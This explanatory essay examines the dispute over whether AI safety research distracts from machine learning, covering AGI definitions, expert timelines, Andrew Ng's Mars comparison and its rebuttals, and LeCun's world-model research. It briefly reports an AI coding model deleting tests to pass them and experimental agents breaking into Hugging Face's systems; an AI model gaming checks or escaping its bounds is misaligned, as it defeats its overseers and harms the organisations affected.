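# Is AI safety research a distraction? The dispute over distant AGI and the priorities of machine learning

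## What the dispute is about

AI safety research is work to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm through misuse, error or loss of human control. Since about 2015, some researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind nearly all current AI, have called this work a distraction, mainly because they think it guards against machines that nobody will build for a long time. Other critics call it a distraction for quite different reasons, two of which conflict with each other.

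### The basic terms

A machine-learning program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For example, a spam filter trained on a hundred thousand emails, with the junk marked as junk, learns which words and senders suggest that a message is junk. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, and in doing so becomes able to answer questions, translate and write software.

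Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. A spam filter falls far short of this. Definitions differ a good deal, but most would include a single system that could keep a firm's accounts, learn contract law when the firm needed a lawyer, and then plan its next product.

Safety research covers many activities. Before a company releases a model, for example, its staff may spend weeks trying to coax instructions for a nerve agent out of it, and then train it to refuse. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make a system pursue what its makers or users intend. Suppose a programmer tells a coding model to make a program pass its tests, and the model deletes the tests. This satisfies the literal request but not the programmer's intent, and alignment researchers look for training methods that prevent such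 failures. Capabilities research aims to make systems able to do more, such as by developing a training method that lets a model solve harder mathematics problems. The line between alignment and capabilities research is blurred. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, saying that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

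A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, and a good one gives a spread of probabilities over years. For example, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at prediction). In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. Summarizing the forecast as "experts expect AGI in 2050" would leave out both the substantial chance of a much earlier date and the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century.

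### Three complaints that share a word

The central complaint is that AGI is far off, so safety work done now is premature, and the people and money would achieve more in machine learning itself. Its best-known form is Andrew Ng's comparison with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a catalogue of objections to work on AI risk, Yampolskiy (2021) lists this one near the top as "Too Far", in an extreme version that places superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) hundreds or even thousands of years away. Yampolskiy, who defends safety work, separately lists the objection that such work is overhead that slows research down. The two objections often go together, but a person could think AGI is quite near and still resent the overhead.

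A second complaint is that machine learning researchers have drifted from technical fundamentals, such as how and why learning algorithms work, toward social-justice concerns such as racial and sexual discrimination. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began requiring most submissions to discuss their social effects, and that rule became one focus of the quarrel. This complaint has little to do with AGI, since someone can object to the rule regardless of when they expect AGI to arrive.

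Others hold that talk of AGI draws attention away from the harms of systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) reported often hearing in the machine-learning community that worries about superintelligence "are a distraction from the *real* problem X", where X might be algorithmic bias, unemployment or data privacy. The 2023 Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* warned that fear of a rogue superintelligence could also distract regulators and the public from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

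Critics who make this complaint give different reasons. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, accept that a future system might go rogue but question the urgency of that risk. They suggest that most people who warn of extinction believe runaway AI is some way off and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee. If so, they argue, present harms that people can already reduce should come first. They add that there is little reason to expect institutions that cannot deal with today's systems to deal with future ones. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, go further and reject the goal of AGI itself, which they regard as a cover for avoiding accountability and abandoning the existing social contract. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, takes a milder position. It accepts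 that long-term risks are serious but objects to focusing only on AGI.

The people who make these complaints want conflicting things. A researcher who thinks that machine learning has drifted toward social justice wants fewer papers on topics such as bias in hiring software, or at least fewer at machine-learning conferences, while critics who worry about present harms want more people working on that subject and more power for them. Both camps may dismiss AGI safety in the same words, but every researcher who moved from AGI safety to hiring bias would please one camp and annoy the other. The only easy way to satisfy both would be to move the work on present harms out of machine learning and into law or sociology, which would leave it with fewer people who understand the systems.

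The timing complaint and the present-harms complaint are more compatible, since both often rest on a belief that AGI is distant. But the two groups would redirect the resources for safety research differently. The timing critics would put more effort into machine learning itself, which yields more capable systems, and some of those would be used for the surveillance and automated decisions that the present-harms critics want to restrain.

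New evidence on timelines also affects the complaints unequally. If AGI turned out to be two years away, the timing complaint would lose its main premise. Lazar and colleagues would lose the part of their case that depends on AGI being distant, but keep the part about who controls the technology. The complaint about drift would be unaffected.

### Why the meaning of AGI changes the answer

People define AGI so differently that the question of how far off it is has no single answer. Hanna and Bender collected some of the competing definitions in 2025. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate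 $100 billion in profit.

Hanna and Bender, a sociologist and a linguist, conclude that the definitions mainly suit the economic arrangements of those who offer them. The profit test is a good example because its result depends on competition as well as capability, so a narrow product with a monopoly could pass while a brilliant system with equally brilliant competitors could fail. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) makes a similar point with less suspicion, noting that many definitions come from the companies building the systems and that each company's definition becomes tied to what its own models do best. OpenAI's own 2026 principles put less weight on AGI than its 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

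The concept of AGI can be useful despite being vague, but a predicted arrival date means very little without a definition. Three kinds of definition show how much the predicted dates can differ.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). If AGI meant solving hard written problems, it would already exist. A wider set of cognitive tests gives a less favourable picture. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures this with tests adapted from those that psychologists use on people. It divides cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory, vision and speed, each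 worth 10% of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, but this added only ten points to its total, the most that any one ability can contribute.

This definition has the support of both Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the claims that companies make for language models, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists to warn of AI's dangers. People can evidently agree on a definition even when they disagree about the risks.

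Definitions based on paid work require different abilities. A job involves remembering what a client said last month, noticing when instructions make no sense and carrying a project through to the end, and good marks on isolated problems do not guarantee any of this. Much also depends on the exact wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that OpenAI's definition leaves open which tasks count and what "most" means. An older term common in expert surveys, "high-level machine intelligence", refers to systems that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a far stricter definition for the forecasts described above. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more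 than five times the cost of human labour. Under that rule, a single profession that was hard to automate could delay AGI for years after AI had taken over most office work. A median forecast of 2050 for such a system is therefore compatible with enormous changes, and enormous dangers, well before then.

Requiring physical skill raises the standard for AGI further. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A model that runs only in a data centre cannot attempt this. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude such abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors. The institute's panel also excludes them. OpenAI's charter does not specify whether physical skill is required, but much economically valuable work consists of lifting, fixing and caring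 for things and people.

Two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus show how much AGI forecasts depend on the definition. In 2026 its forecasters' median date was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI. The weaker standard consists mostly of language tests, plus a video game, while the stronger one includes a robot that can assemble a model car. A newspaper could call either one AGI, but the two forecasts, made by largely the same people, are about three years apart.

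Some people think AGI has already arrived. Musser explains how this can be a serious position in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. A system's generality is separate from its intelligence. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore argues that AGI arrived years ago, with language models. Joscha Bach, who was working on AGI long before it was fashionable, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) would drop the concept of AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that humans are truly general and think AI should specialize.

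None of this settles whether safety research is worth doing, because AI systems could cause the harms it addresses without being general. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the focus on AGI lets people dismiss safety concerns too easily, because nobody can define the threshold or because it seems far away. A system that excelled at breaking into computer networks would be dangerous even if it could do nothing else well.

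### How the dispute developed

Doubts about distant AI risk predate the present dispute. Yampolskiy recounts that in 2009 an expert panel of the field's main professional society was sceptical of both an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI progress by designing better ones, and any large-scale loss of control. The subject reached a wide public with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 and a Future of Life Institute open letter in January 2015, which called for research on making AI safe and beneficial. In response, critics began to argue that safety work was premature. The separate argument about social concerns became prominent in 2020 with the NeurIPS rule. On May 30, 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading scientists and company heads, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should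 be a global priority". Lazar and colleagues published their objection the same day. The public alarm of autumn 2026 came as industry leaders were announcing that AGI had arrived. After the release of GPT-6 Astra that September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. The AGI Society observed that neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

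### What divides the sides

The most obvious disagreement is about how near AGI is. Forecasters have lately tended to underestimate the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that almost everyone had expected less than the previous 18 months delivered. But the date matters only relative to how long it will take to make AGI safe, which is also unknown. Thirty years would be enough if the problem takes five years to solve, but not if it takes forty.

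The dispute is also about whether early safety work will keep its value. People who believe AGI will come from methods nobody has yet invented have reason to expect today's results to be useless by then, while those who expect it to grow out of current language models have reason to start safety work on those models now.

Both sides also make assumptions about the opportunity cost of safety research, which is what the same people, money and attention would have achieved in their best other use. In 2018, Krakovna put this in practical terms by asking what exactly the two kinds of work are competing for. A news story about extinction may crowd out a story about biased software, or it may leave readers more interested in both. Researchers who work on safety might otherwise have built better algorithms, or they might have left the field. These are factual questions, but people have often argued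 about them without looking for evidence.

Evidence can settle only part of the dispute over social justice in machine learning. It can show how much time a conference rule took and whether the rule changed anyone's research. But two people who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about whether a scientist who invents a method should also be held responsible for its uses.

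## The argument that safety work is premature

Andrew Ng made his comparison with Mars in a 2015 interview, when Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were talking about AI wiping out the human race. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and was then working for Baidu, the Chinese search company. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he didn't work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that in a few hundred years people might have colonized Mars and be dying of pollution there, and someone might ask how he could not care about them, but that "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

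Ng said that AI that turned evil might be hundreds or thousands of years off, which was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". When the interviewer asked about the next 40 years, he made no forecast but said that human-level AI would need very different algorithms from the ones that existed. His example was translation programs, which had processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime but translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it.

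Ng did worry about jobs. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that, at a conference that March, he expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years and suggested a basic income or paying people to study. He didn't object to committees on killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it". He was harsher in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on the website Quora from the same year. There he repeated the Mars comparison and added that such fears were already doing harm by leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

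Readers disagreed about how dismissive Ng meant to be. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") is a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write. One commenter took him to mean only that he saw no fruitful problem to work on. Another answered that nobody would compare a worry to overpopulation on Mars unless they thought it was ridiculous. Ng's note when he shared the interview supports the second reading. He hoped that "we can finally lay that argument to rest", since thoughtful researchers such as Yoshua Bengio (who later changed sides) and Yann LeCun had criticized the hype.

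LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, was more careful about the long run. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), he said intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time". In a February 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, he would not rule out people downloading their minds into computers, but he said some things were so far out that they belonged in science fiction and "there's no reason to worry about it just now". The LessWrong discussion also summarizes a video in which LeCun agreed with Musk that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near. Until then, he thought people should discuss the risk but not act on it, partly because the public already overestimated it. *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported that he still thought machines that match human intelligence were decades away.

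### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to replace these impressions with data. In March 2016 the field's main professional society asked 193 of its fellows, all researchers with long records in AI, one question on his behalf. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows (41%) replied, of whom none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never.

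Etzioni published the survey in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline denying that experts see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He justified the headline by calling anything past 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which covered 92.5% of the replies.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Etzioni's survey hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. He and Dafoe added that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore climate change. Bostrom did ask about the threat, in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn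 out badly on balance, or catastrophically.

In a short response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said all three of them agreed on the need for data, but he didn't address the objection that his data concerned only timing.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the headline. The survey is still decent evidence of what senior researchers expected in 2016, but the answer "more than 25 years" groups people who expected superintelligence in 2045 with people who expected it in 2500. The survey was also about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than AGI.

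Much of the dispute may have come from misunderstanding what advocates of safety research believed. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two of them wrote that they expected high-level machine intelligence later than AI scientists tend to. They wanted safety work to begin because they thought it would take several decades, like work on climate change.

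Grace (2017) found signs that this message hadn't got through. She asked machine-learning researchers how much of the concern about AI risk came from misunderstanding of their field, and what people misunderstood. Most of the 118 who answered the first question thought misunderstanding was largely to blame, and she received 74 answers to the second. Grace read several of the most general complaints as a single view. On this view, current systems look impressive in a few demonstrations, but those demonstrations are a large share of what the systems can do. People must specify each problem very precisely, and building even a machine that could get by in the world as well as a rat would be wildly ambitious. Those who hold this view conclude that general AI must be very far away.

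Grace took this seriously enough to move her own forecast later. But she also suspected that many researchers assume nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so when they meet someone who is worried, they conclude that this person expects dangerous AI soon, and they correct the forecast. She called this a weak impression, and the survey didn't test it, but it fits Etzioni's article very well, because he responded to a book about risk with a poll about timing.

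### The reasoning in steps

Put together, the remarks of Ng, LeCun and Etzioni suggest an argument with three premises.

1. AGI is far off, by decades at least and perhaps by centuries.
2. Nobody can make a design safe before the design exists.
3. The people who would do safety research could advance machine learning instead, which does good now.

On this argument, researchers should work on machine learning and leave AGI safety to a later generation. The fact that AGI is distant wouldn't be enough to establish this. Foresters plant oaks that nobody will fell for a century, because they know how to plant an oak and know that it needs a century to grow. Yampolskiy sensibly lists "Too Far" and "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" as separate objections.

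The need for a breakthrough gives less support than it seems to for the claim that AGI is far off. In his Quora answer Ng wrote that everyone in the field hoped for one and that "none of us can predict when there will be one". If no one can predict the date, it may be early. Dafoe and Russell give the example of Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the time, who on September 11, 1933 called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The example shows that an expert can know the existing methods thoroughly and still be badly wrong about when a breakthrough will come. One case can't show that breakthroughs usually come early, and in many fields they have taken much longer.

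If AGI were near but its design were still unknown, safety research would be urgent but would have nothing to work on. The sensible response might then be to delay AGI, and putting more people into machine learning would be an odd choice, since it could bring the danger closer. In practice, if the claim that AGI is distant is wrong, the claim that its design is unknown is probably wrong too, because the most likely reason for AGI to be near is that it will grow out of systems researchers can already study.

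If AGI is a century away but some safety problems don't depend on how it is designed, some early work would be worth doing, and the dispute would be about how many people should do it. A critic could reasonably say twenty and an advocate two thousand. But LeCun's advice to talk without acting would be hard to defend, because working out a problem on paper is somewhere between talking and acting.

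The argument also changes if safety researchers would not otherwise have advanced machine learning. Some might have become philosophers or gone into finance. Their safety work could be useless and still take nothing away from machine learning, so critics could call it a waste of the researchers' time but not a distraction for the field.

One commenter on LessWrong argued that the world has a limited pool of technical talent, so the choice of what to work on is "a zero-sum game" in which every person working on existential risk is lost to technologies that would raise living standards. The commenter also argued that this loss leads to deaths, on the assumption that AGI would conquer disease and ageing. Each researcher who chooses safety would delay AGI by some minutes, hours or days, while by the commenter's count hundreds of thousands of people die unnecessarily every day.

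Another user replied that AI progress has so much more money behind it that safety work is a "blip" in comparison. This is a good answer to the charge that safety research holds back the whole field, but a weaker one to the charge against an individual, because a gifted researcher's work could matter a great deal even if the group of safety researchers is tiny.

A more serious problem is that the calculation is hard to reconcile with the belief that AGI is far off. If AGI is centuries away, the people it would save from disease haven't been born, and the same commenter valued "potential lives" at zero. The deaths count for much only if AGI might arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today, in which case safety work looks far less premature.

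The commenter also asked for evidence, saying researchers should build an AI on a real architecture, put it in a simplified world with traps that offer a means of escape, and see whether it misbehaves in the ways that worried people predict. That is a proposal for safety research, and the commenter objected only to theory based on idealized machines with unlimited computing power, a narrower complaint than the line about a zero-sum game suggests.

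The three premises still leave a gap, because a later generation can take over the work only if it has enough time between seeing the danger and facing it. Etzioni eventually tried to fill this gap with a list of warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. According to *new article from oren etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the signs included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems. A machine that passed the full Turing test, by convincing people in conversation that it was human, would come too late to serve as a warning. The list at least specifies developments that would change critics' minds. But canaries helped miners because the miners could leave quickly, and nobody knows how long it would take to make AGI safe.

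### Where the Mars comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison makes a fair point about planning in ignorance. Anyone writing housing rules for a Martian city in 2015 would have had to guess how many people would live there, where they would get water and whether they would live underground. Most of the rules would be useless by the time anyone arrived. If AGI comes from methods that are just as unfamiliar today, detailed safety work done now may be useless too.

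The comparison to overpopulation on Mars fits the kind of danger less well. Overpopulation builds up slowly, so settlers would notice the crowding long before it killed anyone, and more housing could be built or new arrivals stopped. People who fear losing control of AI have in mind a danger more like a failed landing. They worry that the first system capable of escaping control might do so, and that nobody could then reverse it.

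In the best-known rejoinder, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell argues that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work on a solution. Yampolskiy makes the same argument and adds that superintelligence might come earlier than expected.

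Russell also thought the comparison was persuasive because moving billions of people to Mars sounds absurd, which makes worrying about the consequences sound absurd too. He thought this intuition didn't apply to AI, because companies and governments were already spending huge sums to make it more capable. He suggested that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

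None of this depended on AGI being near. *Russell's Human Compatible*, an Overcoming Bias review of the book that Russell's article came from, quotes his estimate that AGI was about eighty years away, which he thought was more conservative than the typical AI researcher's.

I think the asteroid is the weaker of his two comparisons.

Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, and they know that deflecting it means pushing it, so early work has a clear problem to solve. Ng complained that early work on AGI doesn't. The comparison with air and water answers him more directly, because settlers will need both whatever ship carries them. Russell believed that AI also has a requirement that doesn't depend on the design. Under what he called the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue, but they can't write down everything they care about. A more capable machine will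 pursue the faulty objective more effectively, whatever algorithm it runs on. If he was right, there was already work to do in 2015, though much of it may not apply if AGI doesn't pursue fixed objectives.

### How Ng's case changed

By December 2023 Ng had a different argument. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a US Senate forum, he told senators that he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction, and that talk of extinction was already doing damage. He said some students were staying out of AI because they didn't want to contribute to human extinction. Congress and the White House had limited time for AI, and dramatic fears could distract them from products that were actually risky. The statement doesn't mention Mars or rely on AGI being centuries away.

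He also objected to the regulation these fears might lead to. He argued that large companies that would rather not compete with open-source software had an interest in licensing and reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Ng wanted governments to regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. An electric motor can go into a blender or a weapon, and he thought it made sense to regulate weapons but not motors. By the same reasoning, rules should cover medical and lending software but not single out a model for its size.

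Ng supported his view of extinction risk with a sample calculation for the next 100 years. He gave a leading AI system less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of going rogue with a goal that involved wiping out humanity. He put the chance that other leading systems would fail to raise the alarm or stop it below 1 in 100, and the chance that it would gain the means to kill everyone below 1 in 100. Multiplying these upper limits gives 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but later coverage has treated the figure as his estimate of the odds of extinction.

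The method is useful because critics can see which number to dispute. But the result is very sensitive to those numbers. At 1 in 10 for each step, the total would be 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times higher. Each figure must also be the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. If a flaw in common training methods made one system go rogue, the systems meant to catch it might share the flaw, and 1 in 100 would be far too low. Ng supported his first figure by saying that today's advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm, which is weak evidence about systems a century from now.

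In the statement, Ng also asked Congress to fund government agencies to develop realistic scenarios for AI risks, including catastrophic ones, and to estimate their probabilities. He expected this work to show that most of the fears were unrealistic. But asking for public money to study catastrophic AI risk fits awkwardly with his 2015 position, and he no longer said that nobody could work on the subject productively.

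Ng has continued to hold this view. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), a letter in his newsletter, he wrote that exaggerated fears cause real harm and that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those who release open models. The same month, in NBC News' *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited'*, he said that training still took so much manual work that it could never lead to AGI on its own. QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026) reports that he thinks AGI is decades away. In 2015 he had spoken of hundreds or thousands of years, but he was talking about AI turning evil, which he might expect to come later than AGI, if at all.

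Ng did not change his mind during the public alarm of autumn 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that in September Ng told Bloomberg TV the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". Ng accused the industry of stoking them for publicity and to shape regulation, as he thought it had done earlier in the boom. Constantin's outlet investigated the warnings, which began when an Anthropic researcher resigned, and found people imitating one another but no coordinated campaign. In any case, the motives of the people who warn would prove little. Yampolskiy points out that AI researchers also have a reason to play down the risk, because their careers and stock options depend on AI developing freely.

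Ng last addressed the question in an interview with The Economist on October 13, 2026. *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that he said AI posed no significant existential risk and that alarm distracted policy makers from concrete problems. He gave the example of fake intimate images made without a person's consent, which he thought deserved strict laws. Earlier that month, LeCun had also said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

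The interviewer also raised a case in which experimental OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ng said this was an engineering problem to solve, not a sign of a coming catastrophe. He compared AI to commercial aviation, which became safer as engineers found and fixed faults.

Ng concedes more with that comparison than he did with the one to Mars. Engineers who find out why an agent escaped, and then build better safeguards and monitoring, are doing AI safety research by most definitions, and Ng evidently thinks they can do it productively now. He still rejects the extreme scenarios and the rules that people propose because of them. Aviation engineers also learned much of what they know from crashes, and after each one they could still study the wreckage and improve other aircraft. People who fear a permanent loss of control doubt that anyone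 could learn from AI's worst failure in the same way.

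## Why some researchers think AGI is far off

Andrew Ng expects AGI to take decades, partly because training still needs so much manual work. Other researchers have given more detailed reasons for expecting it to take a long time. Most of their arguments are about what AI systems can do, and others are about how fast new capabilities change jobs and daily life. The two are easy to confuse, but someone could expect AGI in 2030 and still think that most offices will look much the same in 2035.

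### Learning from text and learning from the world

Yann LeCun thinks language models fall short because they learn from text and so have no good model of the physical world. In November 2025 he told Mark Zuckerberg he was leaving Meta, and he has since raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs, a company that builds "world models". At a Paris conference in July 2026, he said language models were useful and handled sequences of symbols well, but would not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

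A world model lets a system predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. People seem to use something like one when they move a glass away from the edge of a table so that no one knocks it off.

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. During training, it receives a stretch of text and gives every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word) a probability. Training then adjusts the model so that the word that came next gets a higher probability. After "the glass fell off the table and", for example, the model learns to favour "broke" over "sang". This works because the vocabulary is finite, so the model can give each entry a probability.

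Nobody could write out a similar list of every possible next frame of a video. The glass could break into countless patterns of shards, and a network that has to predict a single frame tends to produce a blurred average of them. LeCun proposes predicting a summary of what comes next instead of the picture itself. He calls the method a joint embedding predictive architecture, and in outline it has four steps.

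1. A network called an encoder turns a clip of the glass near the edge into a list of numbers, its representation.
2. An encoder also turns the clip that follows into a list of numbers.
3. A predictor takes the list for the earlier clip, plus any action, such as a push, and estimates the list for the later clip.
4. Training adjusts the networks to bring the estimate closer to the actual list.

If E is the encoder, P the predictor, x the earlier clip, a the action and y the later clip, training reduces the distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y). The encoder can drop details nobody could predict, such as the shape of each shard, and keep the fact that the glass will fall and break. The encoder could also make every prediction perfect but useless by giving every clip the same list of numbers, so designers add a rule that forces different clips to have different lists.

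A system with such a model can plan by predicting the result of several pushes and choosing the one that ends closest to its goal. LeCun expects machines to need this ability to cope with situations they weren't trained for, because it lets them work out what an unfamiliar action would do before taking it.

LeCun also bases an argument on the amount of data children take in. By his usual estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with the optic nerves carrying about 2 million bytes a second, or roughly 100 trillion bytes in total. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But the number of bytes doesn't measure how much anyone could learn from them. A child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing. Children born blind also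 learn to reason, though LeCun could answer that they explore the world by touch.

The method has had some success. In June 2025 LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. In a new laboratory, a robot arm using it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them where the researchers wanted 65% to 80% of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the system is still far from being able to work in a home kitchen.

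LeCun's case against language models has changed more than his case for world models. In talks in 2023, he argued that language models were bound to go wrong in long answers. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n words stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of staying on course, and one of 10,000 words has almost none. The formula assumes that a model can't notice and correct a mistake, an assumption that has not held up well.

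박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He added that AI develops gradually across many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. In May he had told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". According to Capacity's summary, he concluded that human-level AI is not coming any time soon.

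This exception is large because AI research consists mainly of mathematics and software. If AI systems can produce new results in both, they might help invent the methods that LeCun thinks are missing. AGI could then be near even if he is right that it needs world models. His own company is also trying to make AGI arrive sooner.

A more direct reply is that language models may already build world models when they need them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played puzzle games it had never seen. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. Gary Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit models of this kind, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he also wrote that the key question is how robust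 the ability is, and nobody knows. A game on a small coloured grid is far simpler than a kitchen, so this is weaker evidence against LeCun's claim about the physical world than against a general claim that language models can't model anything.

### Skill and the ability to learn

The researcher François Chollet designed those games to test a different objection to language models. He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a system can become skilled at almost anything with enough practice. A chess program may beat any human after millions of games, but it would have to start again to learn draughts. ARC Prize, the foundation behind his tests, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

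François Chollet believes the push for ever larger models blurred the line between memorized skills and general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, "has plateaued on true generalization".

The first two versions of his test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its border. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing old answers helps little.

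ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. At each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. The player might try an action, see a block move and guess that the block has to reach a certain corner. The score compares the number of actions the player uses on each level with the number a person uses on a first attempt. A score of 100% means the player finished every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

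People solved all the games without instructions, while every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported.

The best verified score on games that ARC Prize keeps off the public internet rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, according to Faisal.

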